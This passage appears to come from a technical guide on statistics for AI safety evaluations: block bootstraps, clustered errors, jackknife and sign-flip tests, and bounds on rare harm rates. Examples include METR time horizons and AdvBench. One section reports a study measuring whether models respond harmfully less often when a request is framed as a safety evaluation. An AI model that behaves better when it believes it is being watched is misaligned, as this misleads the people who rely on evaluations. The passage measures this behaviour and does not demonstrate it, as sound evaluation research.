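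The need for spatial blocks also depends on the target. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) summarises a dispute among mapmakers over how to test a model's accuracy. Some studies have found that accuracy looks too high when training and test locations are close together. Others argue that keeping them far apart makes accuracy look too low if the test locations are a random sample of the area to be mapped. The Kathmandu study reports the results of both approaches as bounds. The dispute is mainly about leakage from training data rather than error bars, but clustering raises the same question about sampling. Test locations drawn independently at random need no spatial blocks if the claim is only about the valley being mapped. A claim about other valleys needs data from several of them, with each valley treated as a block.

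Driving scenes usually fall between these cases. A recorded drive has a natural beginning and end, so whole drives make better blocks than arbitrary stretches of road. The analyst needs to cut drives by distance only if a few long ones supply most of the scenes. Separate drives can still be related if they pass through the same junction, because a model that misreads the traffic lights at that junction will probably fail there on every drive, even if the recordings are weeks apart.

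## How the block bootstrap gives a score an interval

The block bootstrap can give an interval for one model's harm rate and for the difference between two models. Permutation tests can show that two models differ, but they can't give an interval for a single model's harm rate.

### Drawing whole blocks

For a benchmark with K known blocks, the method works as follows:

1. Draw K blocks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
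2. Put every item of each drawn block into a new dataset, once for each time the block came up.
3. Recompute the score on the new dataset. To compare two models, score both on the same drawn blocks and subtract.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed scores as the ends of a 95% interval. The standard deviation of those scores is the standard error.

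In the benchmark of 50 templates, model A responded harmfully to all ten requests from one template. The item-level bootstrap omitted all ten responses in about one resample in 24,000. Drawing whole templates omits them in 36% of resamples (0.98⁵⁰) and includes them at least twice in another 26%. The harmful responses are included or omitted as a group, as they would be if the benchmark's author had thought of different templates. As with the block sign flip, the analyst doesn't have to estimate r.

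The block bootstrap is in effect the ordinary bootstrap with a whole block as one observation. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses this fact to prove that its intervals are valid in large samples. The paper studies models that read a record of an agent's actions alongside a written policy and judge whether the agent behaved safely. Each judge evaluated every item eight times, three times with the same policy and five times with a reworded one. The bootstrap draws an item together with all its results. Because the items are independent and the results are bounded, the usual theory applies, however strongly the eight verdicts on one item depend on each other.

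The blocks must be independent, and there must be enough of them to represent the population they came from. With eight blocks, a resample contains only 5.3 different blocks on average. The intervals can be far too narrow when there are few blocks or when only a few of them contain any harmful responses, a problem covered in the next section.

An early test of the block bootstrap in AI evaluation comes from speech recognition, where errors on recordings of the same speaker tend to be correlated. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated two systems transcribing 3,000 utterances, with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true difference when the utterances came in blocks of 30.

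| Correlation within blocks | Coverage, drawing utterances | Coverage, drawing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

The design effect in the last row is 1 + 29 × 0.4 = 12.6, and the earlier formula predicts item-level coverage of 42% for that value. These conditions were good for the block bootstrap because there were 100 blocks, all equal in size and independent by construction.

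Liu and Peng also applied both methods to real recordings. On 235 conversations, the standard error of the difference between two systems rose from 0.074 to 0.116 percentage points when they drew whole conversations instead of single utterances. On recorded meetings, with 135 blocks, it rose from 0.067 to 0.153. The implied r is only about 0.02 in both cases, but it has a large effect because the blocks average 60 and 190 utterances. The improvements they were testing, 1.47 and 1.80 points, were much larger than either standard error. The meeting interval may still be a little narrow, because each block is one speaker in one meeting, so the bootstrap treats the four speakers in a meeting as independent. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) runs the same bootstrap on blocks inferred from the data, which creates other problems.

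### The clustered standard error

For an average score, a formula gives nearly the same answer without any resampling. Write T_g for the total score of block g, m_g for its number of items, and s̄ for the mean score over all n items. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ(T_g − m_g s̄)²].

Each term in the sum is the difference between a block's total and the total an average block of its size would have. Miller derives the same quantity by treating the mean as a regression on a constant, and writes it as a sum of products over all pairs of items in a block. Squaring a block's total deviation gives exactly those products. A comparison of two models uses paired differences instead of scores.

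With equal blocks, the bootstrap standard error for a mean converges to this formula as the number of resamples grows:

1. Every resampled total is a sum of K independent draws from the list of K block totals.
2. One draw has variance Σ(T_g − T̄)²/K, where T̄ is the average block total.
3. The sum of K draws therefore has variance Σ(T_g − T̄)². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean, and with equal blocks T̄ is the same as m_g s̄.

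The 80-item example had eight templates with net counts of 6, 5, 4, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 62. The standard error is √62/80 = 0.098, compared with 0.051 if the items were independent. (The sign flip gave a variance of 80 because it measures the counts from zero, its null hypothesis, instead of from their average.)

Both the formula and the bootstrap slightly underestimate the variance on average. Block totals lie closer to their own average than to the true average, which shrinks the expected sum of squares by a factor of (K − 1)/K. The usual correction multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1). For eight blocks, this raises the standard error from 0.098 to 0.105. Miller's formula omits the correction, which hardly matters for the benchmarks he considered. For MGSM, which has 250 blocks, the correction would add 0.2% to the standard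 error.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Items treated as independent | 5.1 | 5.1 to 24.9 |
| Clustered formula | 9.8 | −4.3 to 34.3 |
| Clustered formula, corrected for eight blocks | 10.5 | −5.6 to 35.6 |
| Block bootstrap, percentiles | 9.8 | −2.5 to 35.0 |

The percentile interval is exact in that it uses all 8⁸ (about 17 million) possible draws. It sits slightly higher than the interval from the uncorrected formula because the block totals are skewed, with three large positive counts and no negative counts of comparable size. Every block interval includes zero, unlike the item-level interval.

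Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. That seems right for a plain harm rate on a benchmark with many templates. *What Proves You Wrong*, the benchmark of research proposals, uses a more complicated estimator, a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's ability from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The bootstrap only requires refitting the model on each resample.

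Drawing whole groups of comparisons widened the intervals in *What Proves You Wrong* by 11% to 27%, but the ranking never changed. The closest two models were 0.52 apart on the ability scale, and the widest new interval measured only 0.33 from end to end. Resampling accounts only for chance variation in which groups the benchmark contains, so it misses any effect of leaving comparisons out. The ranking excluded 250 of the 1,200 comparisons because the judge's verdict was a tie or changed with the order of presentation. When the study counted all 250 as wins for the lower-ranked model, as a worst case, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

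### Redrawing items inside the blocks

A two-stage version draws blocks and then draws items with replacement within each drawn block. It usually overstates the uncertainty, even though it looks closer to how an author works, first choosing a template and then filling it.

A template's observed total already includes chance variation from the author's choice of fillings. Drawing whole templates therefore captures this variation along with the variation between templates, and redrawing the fillings as well counts the variation from fillings twice. In the 80-item example, the second stage adds the within-template variances, which sum to 10.0, to the 62 from the first stage, so the standard error becomes √72/80 = 0.106. This is close to the corrected value of 0.105 by coincidence. The two adjustments are unrelated, and only the correction for having eight blocks shrinks as the number of blocks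 grows.

For equal blocks of m items, and leaving aside the small correction for K, the two versions give these variances for the mean on average:

one stage: (σ²/K) × [r + (1 − r)/m]
two stages: (σ²/K) × [r + (1 − r)/m + (1 − r)(m − 1)/m²].

Redrawing items within each block inflates the standard error most when the dependence is weak. With ten items per template, the two-stage standard error is 38% too large at r = 0, 19% too large at r = 0.1 and 4% too large at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the items in a block are all alike, so redrawing them changes nothing.

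Redrawing items makes sense if the analyst is interested only in the templates in the benchmark. The analyst then keeps every template exactly once and redraws only the fillings inside it.

### Unequal blocks

When blocks differ in size, the number of items varies from one resample to the next. In the benchmark with 40 templates of 5 requests and 10 templates of 30, a resample of 50 templates contains 10 large ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The number of requests in a resample therefore averages 500, with a standard deviation of 71.

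The resampled score therefore has to be a ratio of harmful responses to requests, both counted in the resample. If a model were harmful on 90% of requests from every template, a resample of 600 requests would contain 540 harmful responses, and dividing by the original 500 would give an impossible harm rate of 108%. The clustered formula accounts for the changing denominator by subtracting m_g s̄ from each block's total. It is only approximate for a ratio, but the approximation is good when there are many blocks and none is dominant. Word error rate, the measure in Liu and Peng's study, is also a ratio, of errors to words.

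Analysts also have to decide whether to weight every item equally or every block equally. Suppose the model is harmful on 20% of requests from the large templates and 5% from the small ones. Weighting items equally gives a harm rate of 14%, which is the chance of a harmful response to a request picked at random from the benchmark. Weighting templates equally gives 8%, the chance for a request from a template picked at random. Either rate can be a sensible target, and the bootstrap can give an interval for either. Drawing whole templates doesn't by itself change the weighting.

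Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested whether language models notice and handle mistakes in data tables. They resampled blocks while weighting every instance equally, and they calculated one interval with two definitions of a block. Detailed instructions for handling the mistakes raised one model's accuracy by 6.4 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 11.2 when the blocks were whole source tables and 1.0 to 11.7 when they were base tasks.

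That is slightly surprising, because several base tasks can share a source table, and larger blocks normally give wider intervals. Larger blocks can give narrower intervals if tasks from the same table tend to deviate from the mean in opposite directions. This can also happen by chance, because a standard error estimated from only 27 source tables is quite noisy.

### Blocks along a route or across a map

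For driving scenes or map tiles, the analyst has to choose the blocks. If they cut 600 consecutive scenes into 30 runs of 20, the resulting interval depends on where the first cut falls. In 1989 the statistician Hans Künsch proposed using every run of 20 consecutive scenes, of which there are 581 (scenes 1–20, 2–21 and so on). This moving-blocks bootstrap draws 30 of the overlapping runs with replacement, joins them end to end, and recomputes the score. In long series, the overlap reduces the variance of the estimated variance by about a third compared with fixed cuts.

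Every series built this way has its joins in the same places, after scenes 20, 40, 60 and so on. Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano's stationary bootstrap, published in 1994, makes the run lengths random. It starts at a random scene. At each step it moves to the next scene with probability 1 − 1/b or jumps to a random scene with probability 1/b, so the runs average b scenes. After the last scene of the route, the next scene is the first. The resampled series then has the same statistical behaviour at every position, which is what "stationary" means.

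Both methods require a block length, and the best one is a compromise:

- Short blocks lose the covariance between scenes on opposite sides of a join. Once blocks are longer than the range of the dependence, the loss per join stays about the same, so the estimated variance falls short by roughly c/b for some constant c.
- Long blocks leave fewer distinct stretches of data to compare. The estimate becomes noisier, with a variance of roughly d × b/n for some constant d.

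The expected squared error is about c²/b² + d × b/n. It is smallest when b³ = 2c²n/d, so the best block length for estimating a variance grows in proportion to n^(1/3).

In the earlier driving example, the correlation between successive paired differences was 0.6. If the block sums are roughly normal, the best length for moving blocks is then about 15 scenes on the 600-scene route. On a route eight times as long, the best length only doubles, to about 30 scenes. With 15-scene blocks on the 600-scene route, the standard error is still about 6% too small on average, so a nominal 95% interval has about 93% coverage.

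On a map, a square block with sides of b tiles contains b² tiles, and the covariance it loses is proportional to its perimeter. The shortfall per tile is again about c/b, but the noise is now about d × b²/n, where n is the total number of tiles. The side length that minimises c²/b² + d × b²/n grows as n^(1/4). A map with 16 times as many tiles therefore needs blocks twice as wide, and has four times as many of them.

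These rates describe how block length should grow, but the right length for a particular dataset depends on how slowly the dependence fades, which the analyst still has to estimate. A list of templated prompts has no meaningful order, so the blocks in a moving-blocks bootstrap would only reflect how somebody sorted the file.

### METR's time horizons

METR, which evaluates AI agents partly to assess the risks of autonomy, uses a three-level bootstrap to compute intervals for a model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

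In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each family has 1 to 20 similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. To get the interval, METR draws families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time.

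METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, which is a compromise between counting items equally and counting blocks equally. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a single-task family. It would have 16 times the weight if items counted equally, and the same weight if blocks counted equally. METR recomputes the weights in every resample.

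Redrawing tasks and attempts probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide, for the reason given above. Redrawing attempts should add little of the extra width. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If its success rate on the remaining third averaged about half, the correlation between attempts at the same task was at least two-thirds. Redrawing tasks could add more, but many families are small, and redrawing has no effect in a family with only one task.

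The intervals are very wide. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In both cases the upper end is further from the estimate than the lower end, even as a ratio, because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. A percentile interval can be asymmetric like this, unlike one computed as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

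In a separate check, METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap includes it. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, and the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. That is mildly reassuring, although the two suites presumably share many tasks.

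The bootstrap takes the shape of the curve and the human completion times as given. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, though the results generally stayed inside the intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Resampling also can't supply tasks that the suite lacks. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

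METR resamples each model separately instead of pairing them, so its published intervals are a poor guide to whether one model has a longer horizon than another. An analyst comparing two models should draw the same families for both in each resample, refit both curves, and take the percentiles of the ratio of their horizons.

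## Few blocks, unequal blocks and rare harms

The block bootstrap resamples only the blocks already in the benchmark. If there are only eight templates, or if one of fifty templates supplies half the items or all the harmful responses, resampling gives a poor estimate of how much the score would change if the benchmark were rewritten. The resulting interval is usually too narrow.

### Estimating a spread from a handful of blocks

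An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score is correct if the standard error is known. But the analyst has to estimate it from K block totals, and the estimate is noisy when K is small. When the totals happen to lie close together, the estimated standard error is too small and a false positive is more likely. Overestimates don't offset this, because the false-positive rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points from its nominal 5% but can rise by much more. The clustered formula also underestimates the variance on average, by the factor (K − 1)/K derived in the previous section.

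Student's t distribution gives the exact size of the error for equal blocks with normally distributed totals. It describes the ratio of a mean to its estimated standard error, and its tails are heavier when the estimate uses fewer values. With K blocks, it has K − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Blocks | False positives, clustered formula and ±1.96 | False positives, with the K/(K − 1) correction | Multiplier that gives 5% |
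|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 12% | 2.78 |
| 8 | 11% | 9% | 2.36 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.01 |

Percentile intervals from the block bootstrap have much the same problem, since their width reflects the uncorrected standard error.

The simplest fix is to apply the correction and replace 1.96 with the multiplier in the last column. For the 80-item benchmark with eight templates, this widens the interval for the gap between the models from [−5.6, 35.6] to [−9.9, 39.9] points.

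Real blocks are rarely equal or normally distributed, so the figures in the table are close to the best case. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 clusters. The calculation behind the table gives 7% to 9% for the same range.

### One block that dominates

A t multiplier doesn't help when one block is much larger than the others. Suppose the paired difference is the same for every item in a template and varies roughly normally between templates. The multiplier then doesn't help a benchmark that takes 250 of its 500 items from one template and ten from each of 25 others, even though 26 blocks seems like enough.

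The clustered formula measures how far each block lies from the overall mean. But the large template supplies half of that mean, so its deviation is only half its distance from the mean of the other templates. In general, the deviation of a block with a share w of the items is 1 − w times its distance from the mean of the other blocks. In this example, the estimated variance is on average about 30% of the true variance, and a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, even with a t multiplier for 25 degrees of freedom.

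The cluster jackknife reverses the shrinkage. It leaves out each block in turn, recomputes the mean s̄₍₋g₎ without it, and combines the changes:

jackknife standard error = √[((K − 1)/K) × Σ(s̄₍₋g₎ − s̄)²].

Leaving out the large template also removes its influence on the mean, which restores the full deviation. In the example, the jackknife variance is almost exactly right on average, and the false-positive rate falls to roughly 7%.

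*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested jackknife-based methods on clusters of very uneven sizes. Its simulations divided 205,566 observations among 50 clusters in proportion to the number of companies incorporated in each US state. The methods were very robust to the differences in size.

Cluster jackknife standard errors are less reliable when only a few clusters contain the effect being measured. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) studied a method that economists use to evaluate policies introduced in different places at different times. With few clusters, the usual standard errors and a bootstrap that gives each cluster a random weight both produced too many false positives, often by a wide margin. The jackknife did much better throughout, but it could still produce substantially too many when few clusters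 had adopted the policy. The equivalent in a benchmark is an attribute that only a few templates have.

### One estimate per block

Another approach avoids pooling the items at all. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, published in 2010, proposed three steps:

1. Estimate the quantity of interest separately in each block. For two models, this is the average paired difference within the block.
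2. Take the mean of the K estimates, and divide it by their standard deviation over √K.
3. Compare the ratio with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

With blocks of equal size, this matches the corrected clustered formula with a t multiplier. With blocks of unequal size, it still gives every block the same weight, so it tests the gap on an average template rather than an average item.

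The method's main advantage is that it allows block estimates to differ greatly in precision. Ibragimov and Müller rely on Bakirov and Székely's theorem that, for independent normal values with the same mean, unequal variances cannot push a t-test's false-positive rate above its nominal level. The theorem holds for any significance level up to 8.3%.

To see why, suppose one estimate, X, is far from zero and the other K − 1 are almost zero. The mean is then about X/K and the standard deviation divided by √K is about |X|/K, so their ratio is about 1 or −1, which is never significant at the 5% level. A very noisy block therefore makes this test conservative, whereas the dominant block in the previous example made the clustered formula understate the uncertainty.

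Ibragimov and Müller simulated ten blocks of 50 observations, with the observations in each block correlated over time. Across ten designs, their test had false-positive rates between 3.8% and 5.3%. Clustered standard errors with a t multiplier gave rates between 4.9% and 14.7%, with the highest when blocks differed most in how much information they held.

They also simulated data on an 8-by-16 grid, where correlation fades with distance, as it does between map tiles. The table shows false-positive rates for two strengths of dependence.

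| Method | Neighbours correlated at 0.14 | Neighbours correlated at 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells treated as independent | 15.1% | 39.8% |
| t-test on 16 blocks | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| t-test on 8 blocks | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| t-test on 4 blocks | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Fewer, larger blocks again bring the rate closer to 5% but reduce power. With independent observations, the largest loss of power compared with knowing the true variance is 5.8 percentage points with 16 blocks, 13 points with 8 blocks and 32 points with 4 blocks.

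More items per block can't always recover that power. Suppose model A is worse than B by the same amount on three of eight templates, and the two are equal on the other five. As the number of fillings per template grows, the t statistic approaches 2.05, below the 2.36 needed for significance with eight blocks. If A is worse on four templates, it approaches 2.65, which is significant. This is reasonable for a test meant to generalise to new templates, since a difference on three templates is little evidence about others, however many fillings each one has.

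### Flipping signs with a few blocks

In 2008, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every block in every resample and changes only the signs of its deviations:

1. Assume a value for the gap between the models, usually zero, and subtract it from every paired difference. What remains are the residuals.
2. For each block, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs.
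3. Add the assumed gap back, and recompute the estimated gap. Its distance from the assumed value, divided by its clustered standard error, is the test statistic.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of draws whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

When the assumed gap is zero, the residuals are the paired differences themselves, and the procedure becomes the block sign flip with a standard error in the denominator. If the blocks are equal, the denominator doesn't change the ranking of the sign patterns, so the p-value is the same as for the block sign flip, which is 0.25 in the eight-template example.

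In the original simulations, the test performed well with as few as five clusters, but Ritzwoller and colleagues know of only one theoretical analysis of the method with a small, fixed number of clusters. That analysis appears to require that the explanatory variables have similar distributions in every cluster. A plain comparison of two models has no explanatory variables, so this condition should cause little trouble. It could matter if an analyst adjusts for prompt length or language and some templates contain only short English prompts.

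Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, avoid that requirement by computing one estimate per block and flipping the signs of these estimates. They showed that the estimates need only become symmetric around the assumed value as the number of items per block grows, while the number of blocks stays fixed. The blocks can differ in variance and internal dependence. This kind of test kept its false-positive rate close to 5% in the ten-cluster simulation described earlier.

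*On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* adds that dividing the test statistic by a standard error does not change the result of this test, and that the confidence interval, which contains every value the test would not reject, is always a single unbroken range. The paper describes the method as usable with as few as five clusters, but a two-sided test at the 5% level cannot reject with fewer than six.

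| Method | p-value, eight templates | 95% interval (points) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected clustered formula, ±1.96 | 0.15 | −5.6 to 35.6 | many blocks |
| t multiplier, or one estimate per block | 0.20 | −9.9 to 39.9 | normal block estimates |
| Sign changes, including the wild cluster bootstrap | 0.25 | −10 to 45 | symmetric block estimates |

The evidence against model A is weak under all three methods. The sign-change interval extends higher because the large counts in the example are all positive.

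The assumption of symmetry is harder to justify for templates than for the data economists usually analyze. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) lists three requirements for the test by Canay and colleagues: no block may have a negligible share of the data, different blocks must be independent, and dependence within a block must be weak enough for the block's average to approach a normal distribution. A region of a country might meet the last requirement because it contains many largely unrelated towns, but a template often doesn't because its wording affects every item made from it. Adding fillings then brings the block average closer to that template's own value, which can come from a very skewed distribution.

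Ibragimov and Müller discuss the same problem in a survey where all households in a village are alike. Their t-test remains valid if the villages' true values follow a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre and different variances. These mixtures include many heavy-tailed distributions, but all are symmetric. Rare but severe failures make the distribution asymmetric, which invalidated the sign-flip test earlier and would invalidate the t-test too.

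An analyst can make the normality assumption more plausible by grouping many separately written templates into a few broad blocks, such as types of harm, because the average over 20 templates is closer to normally distributed than the value for one. But grouping leaves fewer blocks, and it can't help if harm is so rare that most blocks contain none.

### When no response is harmful

Suppose a model answers 520 harmful requests and never responds harmfully. Every bootstrap resample then has a harm rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The clustered and jackknife standard errors are also zero, as is the standard deviation of the per-block estimates.

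Sign flipping has the same problem when no harms are observed. If the assumed harm rate is 0.1%, every block lies below it, so the p-value is the smallest that K blocks allow. With six or more blocks, the test rejects every harm rate above zero, and the interval again contains only zero. If neither of two models produces a harm, the block sign-flip test comparing them gives p = 1, but their harm rates could still be quite different and the benchmark too small to show it.

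Bootstrap intervals can cover the true harm rate too rarely when harm is concentrated in a few templates. Suppose a model responds harmfully to every request from 2% of templates and to none from the rest, so the true harm rate is 2%. A benchmark of 50 random templates has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no harmful template. The bootstrap interval is then 0% to 0%, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate at most 64% of the time.

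If the benchmark includes exactly one such template, the block bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 6%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for one template out of 50 runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. It is calculated from binomial probabilities, without a normal approximation, and contains every rate compatible with the observed count.

This kind of reasoning also works for a count of zero. With n independent prompts and a harm rate p, the chance of no harmful responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

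upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

By Kaur's calculation, finding no harmful responses to 520 prompts rules out harm rates above 0.57%, or about one in 174. This holds only if the prompts are independent.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and each template succeeds or fails as a whole. There are then only 52 separate chances to see harm. If all 520 responses are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/52), or 5.6%, which is almost ten times the bound for 520 independent prompts.

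With equal blocks, 5.6% is also a valid bound for any weaker dependence within templates. If a template draws harmful responses at some rate, the probability of seeing at least one in ten attempts is at least that rate. The average harm rate therefore can't exceed the share of templates that would show any harm in ten attempts, and 52 clean templates limit that share to 5.6%. This requires only that the templates are independent draws from the population of interest. With few templates, though, the bound is so high that it is of little use. For 80 harmless responses from eight templates, it is 31%, compared with 3.7% for 80 independent prompts.

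### Between independence and all-or-nothing

Most templates fall between these extremes, and the beta-binomial model describes them. It assumes that each template has its own harm rate and that, given this rate, the tested model's responses to the template's items are independent. The rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes.

The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. The average harm rate is a/(a + b), and the intra-block correlation is r = 1/(a + b + 1). A template with m items has no harmful responses with probability

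[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next response is harmless if all earlier ones from the template were. The factors increase because every harmless response makes it more likely that the template is safe. Raising the product to the power of K gives the chance that all K templates produce only harmless responses. The upper bound is the average harm rate at which that chance is 5%, with r held fixed.

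| r | Chance of a clean result if the true harm rate is 1% | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.82% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

These figures are for 52 templates of ten prompts each. With r = 0.5, a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time would give no harmful responses in more than one in five runs of the full benchmark.

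The last column divides 520 by the design effect and puts the result into the formula for independent prompts. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent yes-or-no trials, and an effective sample size doesn't count trials and is usually not a whole number. At r = 0.1, it would be 273.7 prompts. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts together with a second interval from a method that models the dependence directly, either a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations (a regression method that allows for correlation within groups).

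The shortcut is too pessimistic in this table, by more than half at r = 0.3 and r = 0.5. The design effect describes how much a score varies, whereas the bound depends only on the chance of seeing no harm, and the two change differently with r.

However, the beta-binomial bound depends on r, and a clean result contains no information about r, because a benchmark with no harmful responses looks the same whether they would have come singly or in groups. The analyst has to take r from other models' results on the same items, or choose a deliberately high value. The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. If, at r = 0.5, a few templates draw harmful responses about half the time and all the others never do, the bound is 2.9% instead of 2.0%, and the analyst can't tell from the clean result which distribution is right. If an analyst has no good evidence about r, the all-or-nothing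 bound is safer to report.

Kaur shows that positive correlation always raises the chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, and treats this as limiting what benchmarks can certify. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts keep that chance below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, and that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has enough. But Golchin and Wetter found near-copies in AdvBench, which leave it with between 58 and about 290 distinct requests. If near-copies succeed or fail together, even 290 is too few, and the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result is between 1% and 5%.

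There can be even fewer blocks when people or programs actively search for failures. If an expert red-teamer sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial, because a campaign that starts with a poor approach may never leave it. Only a fresh start with a different person or random seed adds another trial. If five such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the next one's chance of success is still 45%.

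Readers of safety reports usually can't make these corrections themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave enough information about dependence to interpret a rate.

### Twenty items and a p-value that moved

When harmful responses are rare but not absent, different methods for clustered data can give very different answers. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a request appears to be part of a safety evaluation. They presented 20 items as an internal evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a neutral request. One analysis compared the base version of the small open model OLMo-3 with the version trained to follow instructions. The two versions together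 gave 84 responses per item, for a total of 1,680 responses but only 20 blocks.

They used a logistic regression, with standard errors clustered by item, to estimate how that training changed the effect of the evaluation framing. For harmful responses, the p-value was 0.025. They then ran a block bootstrap with 1,000 draws, keeping each item's 84 responses together. For each draw, they refitted the regression and divided the new estimate by its own standard error. The bootstrap p-value was 0.18.

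For refusals, the same procedure on the same 20 items moved the p-value only from 0.050 to 0.062. The instruction-trained model refused about half of the requests but responded harmfully to only 48 of 840, so the rarity of harm seems to have caused the larger change for harmful responses. Of those 48 responses, 29 came from a single item, and 12 of the 20 items had none.

Burnat and Davidson trace the change to resamples with very few harmful responses, where the regression's standard error becomes unstable. They dropped 26 of the 1,000 resamples because the regression couldn't be fitted to them. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. They attribute the 0.18 to a known fault of this bootstrap with few clusters and rare events, and keep 0.025 as their main result.

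The p-value of 0.025 is too low because it assumes a normal distribution for a statistic based on only 20 blocks. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives about 0.037. The unstable resamples also reflect a real weakness in the data. A bootstrap draw of 20 items leaves out any given item 36% of the time, so more than a third of the resamples omit the item behind most of the instruction-trained model's harmful responses. But the 0.18 depends on standard errors that are unreliable in those resamples. The data support the direction of the effect better than they support any particular p-value.

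A simpler comparison from the same study avoids the regression. The instruction-trained model responded harmfully less often under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing on six items, and equally often on the other 14. A block sign flip gives p = 2/2⁶ = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six non-zero blocks. If one of those six items had differed in the opposite direction, even by the smallest amount, the p-value would have been at least 0.06.

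## Block resampling compared with multilevel models on AI evaluation data

A multilevel model describes the dependence between items by giving each block its own harm rate and assuming that these rates come from a common distribution. Data from the other blocks can then inform the estimate for a small block. Block resampling preserves the dependence without assuming such a distribution, but it works poorly with few blocks or few harms, which is where a multilevel model could help most.

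### A harm rate for every template

For yes-or-no scores, the simplest multilevel model is the beta-binomial model, which gave upper bounds for clean results in the previous section. For template g, with m_g items and Y_g harmful responses,

θ_g ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))
Y_g ~ Binomial(m_g, θ_g).

Here θ_g is the template's own harm rate and θ is the average rate over all templates that might have been written. The number d describes how similar the templates' rates are, with r = 1/(d + 1). All templates have nearly the same rate when d is large, but when d is close to zero, almost every template either always or never gets a harmful response.

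Given θ and d, the estimate of one template's rate is

(dθ + Y_g)/(d + m_g).

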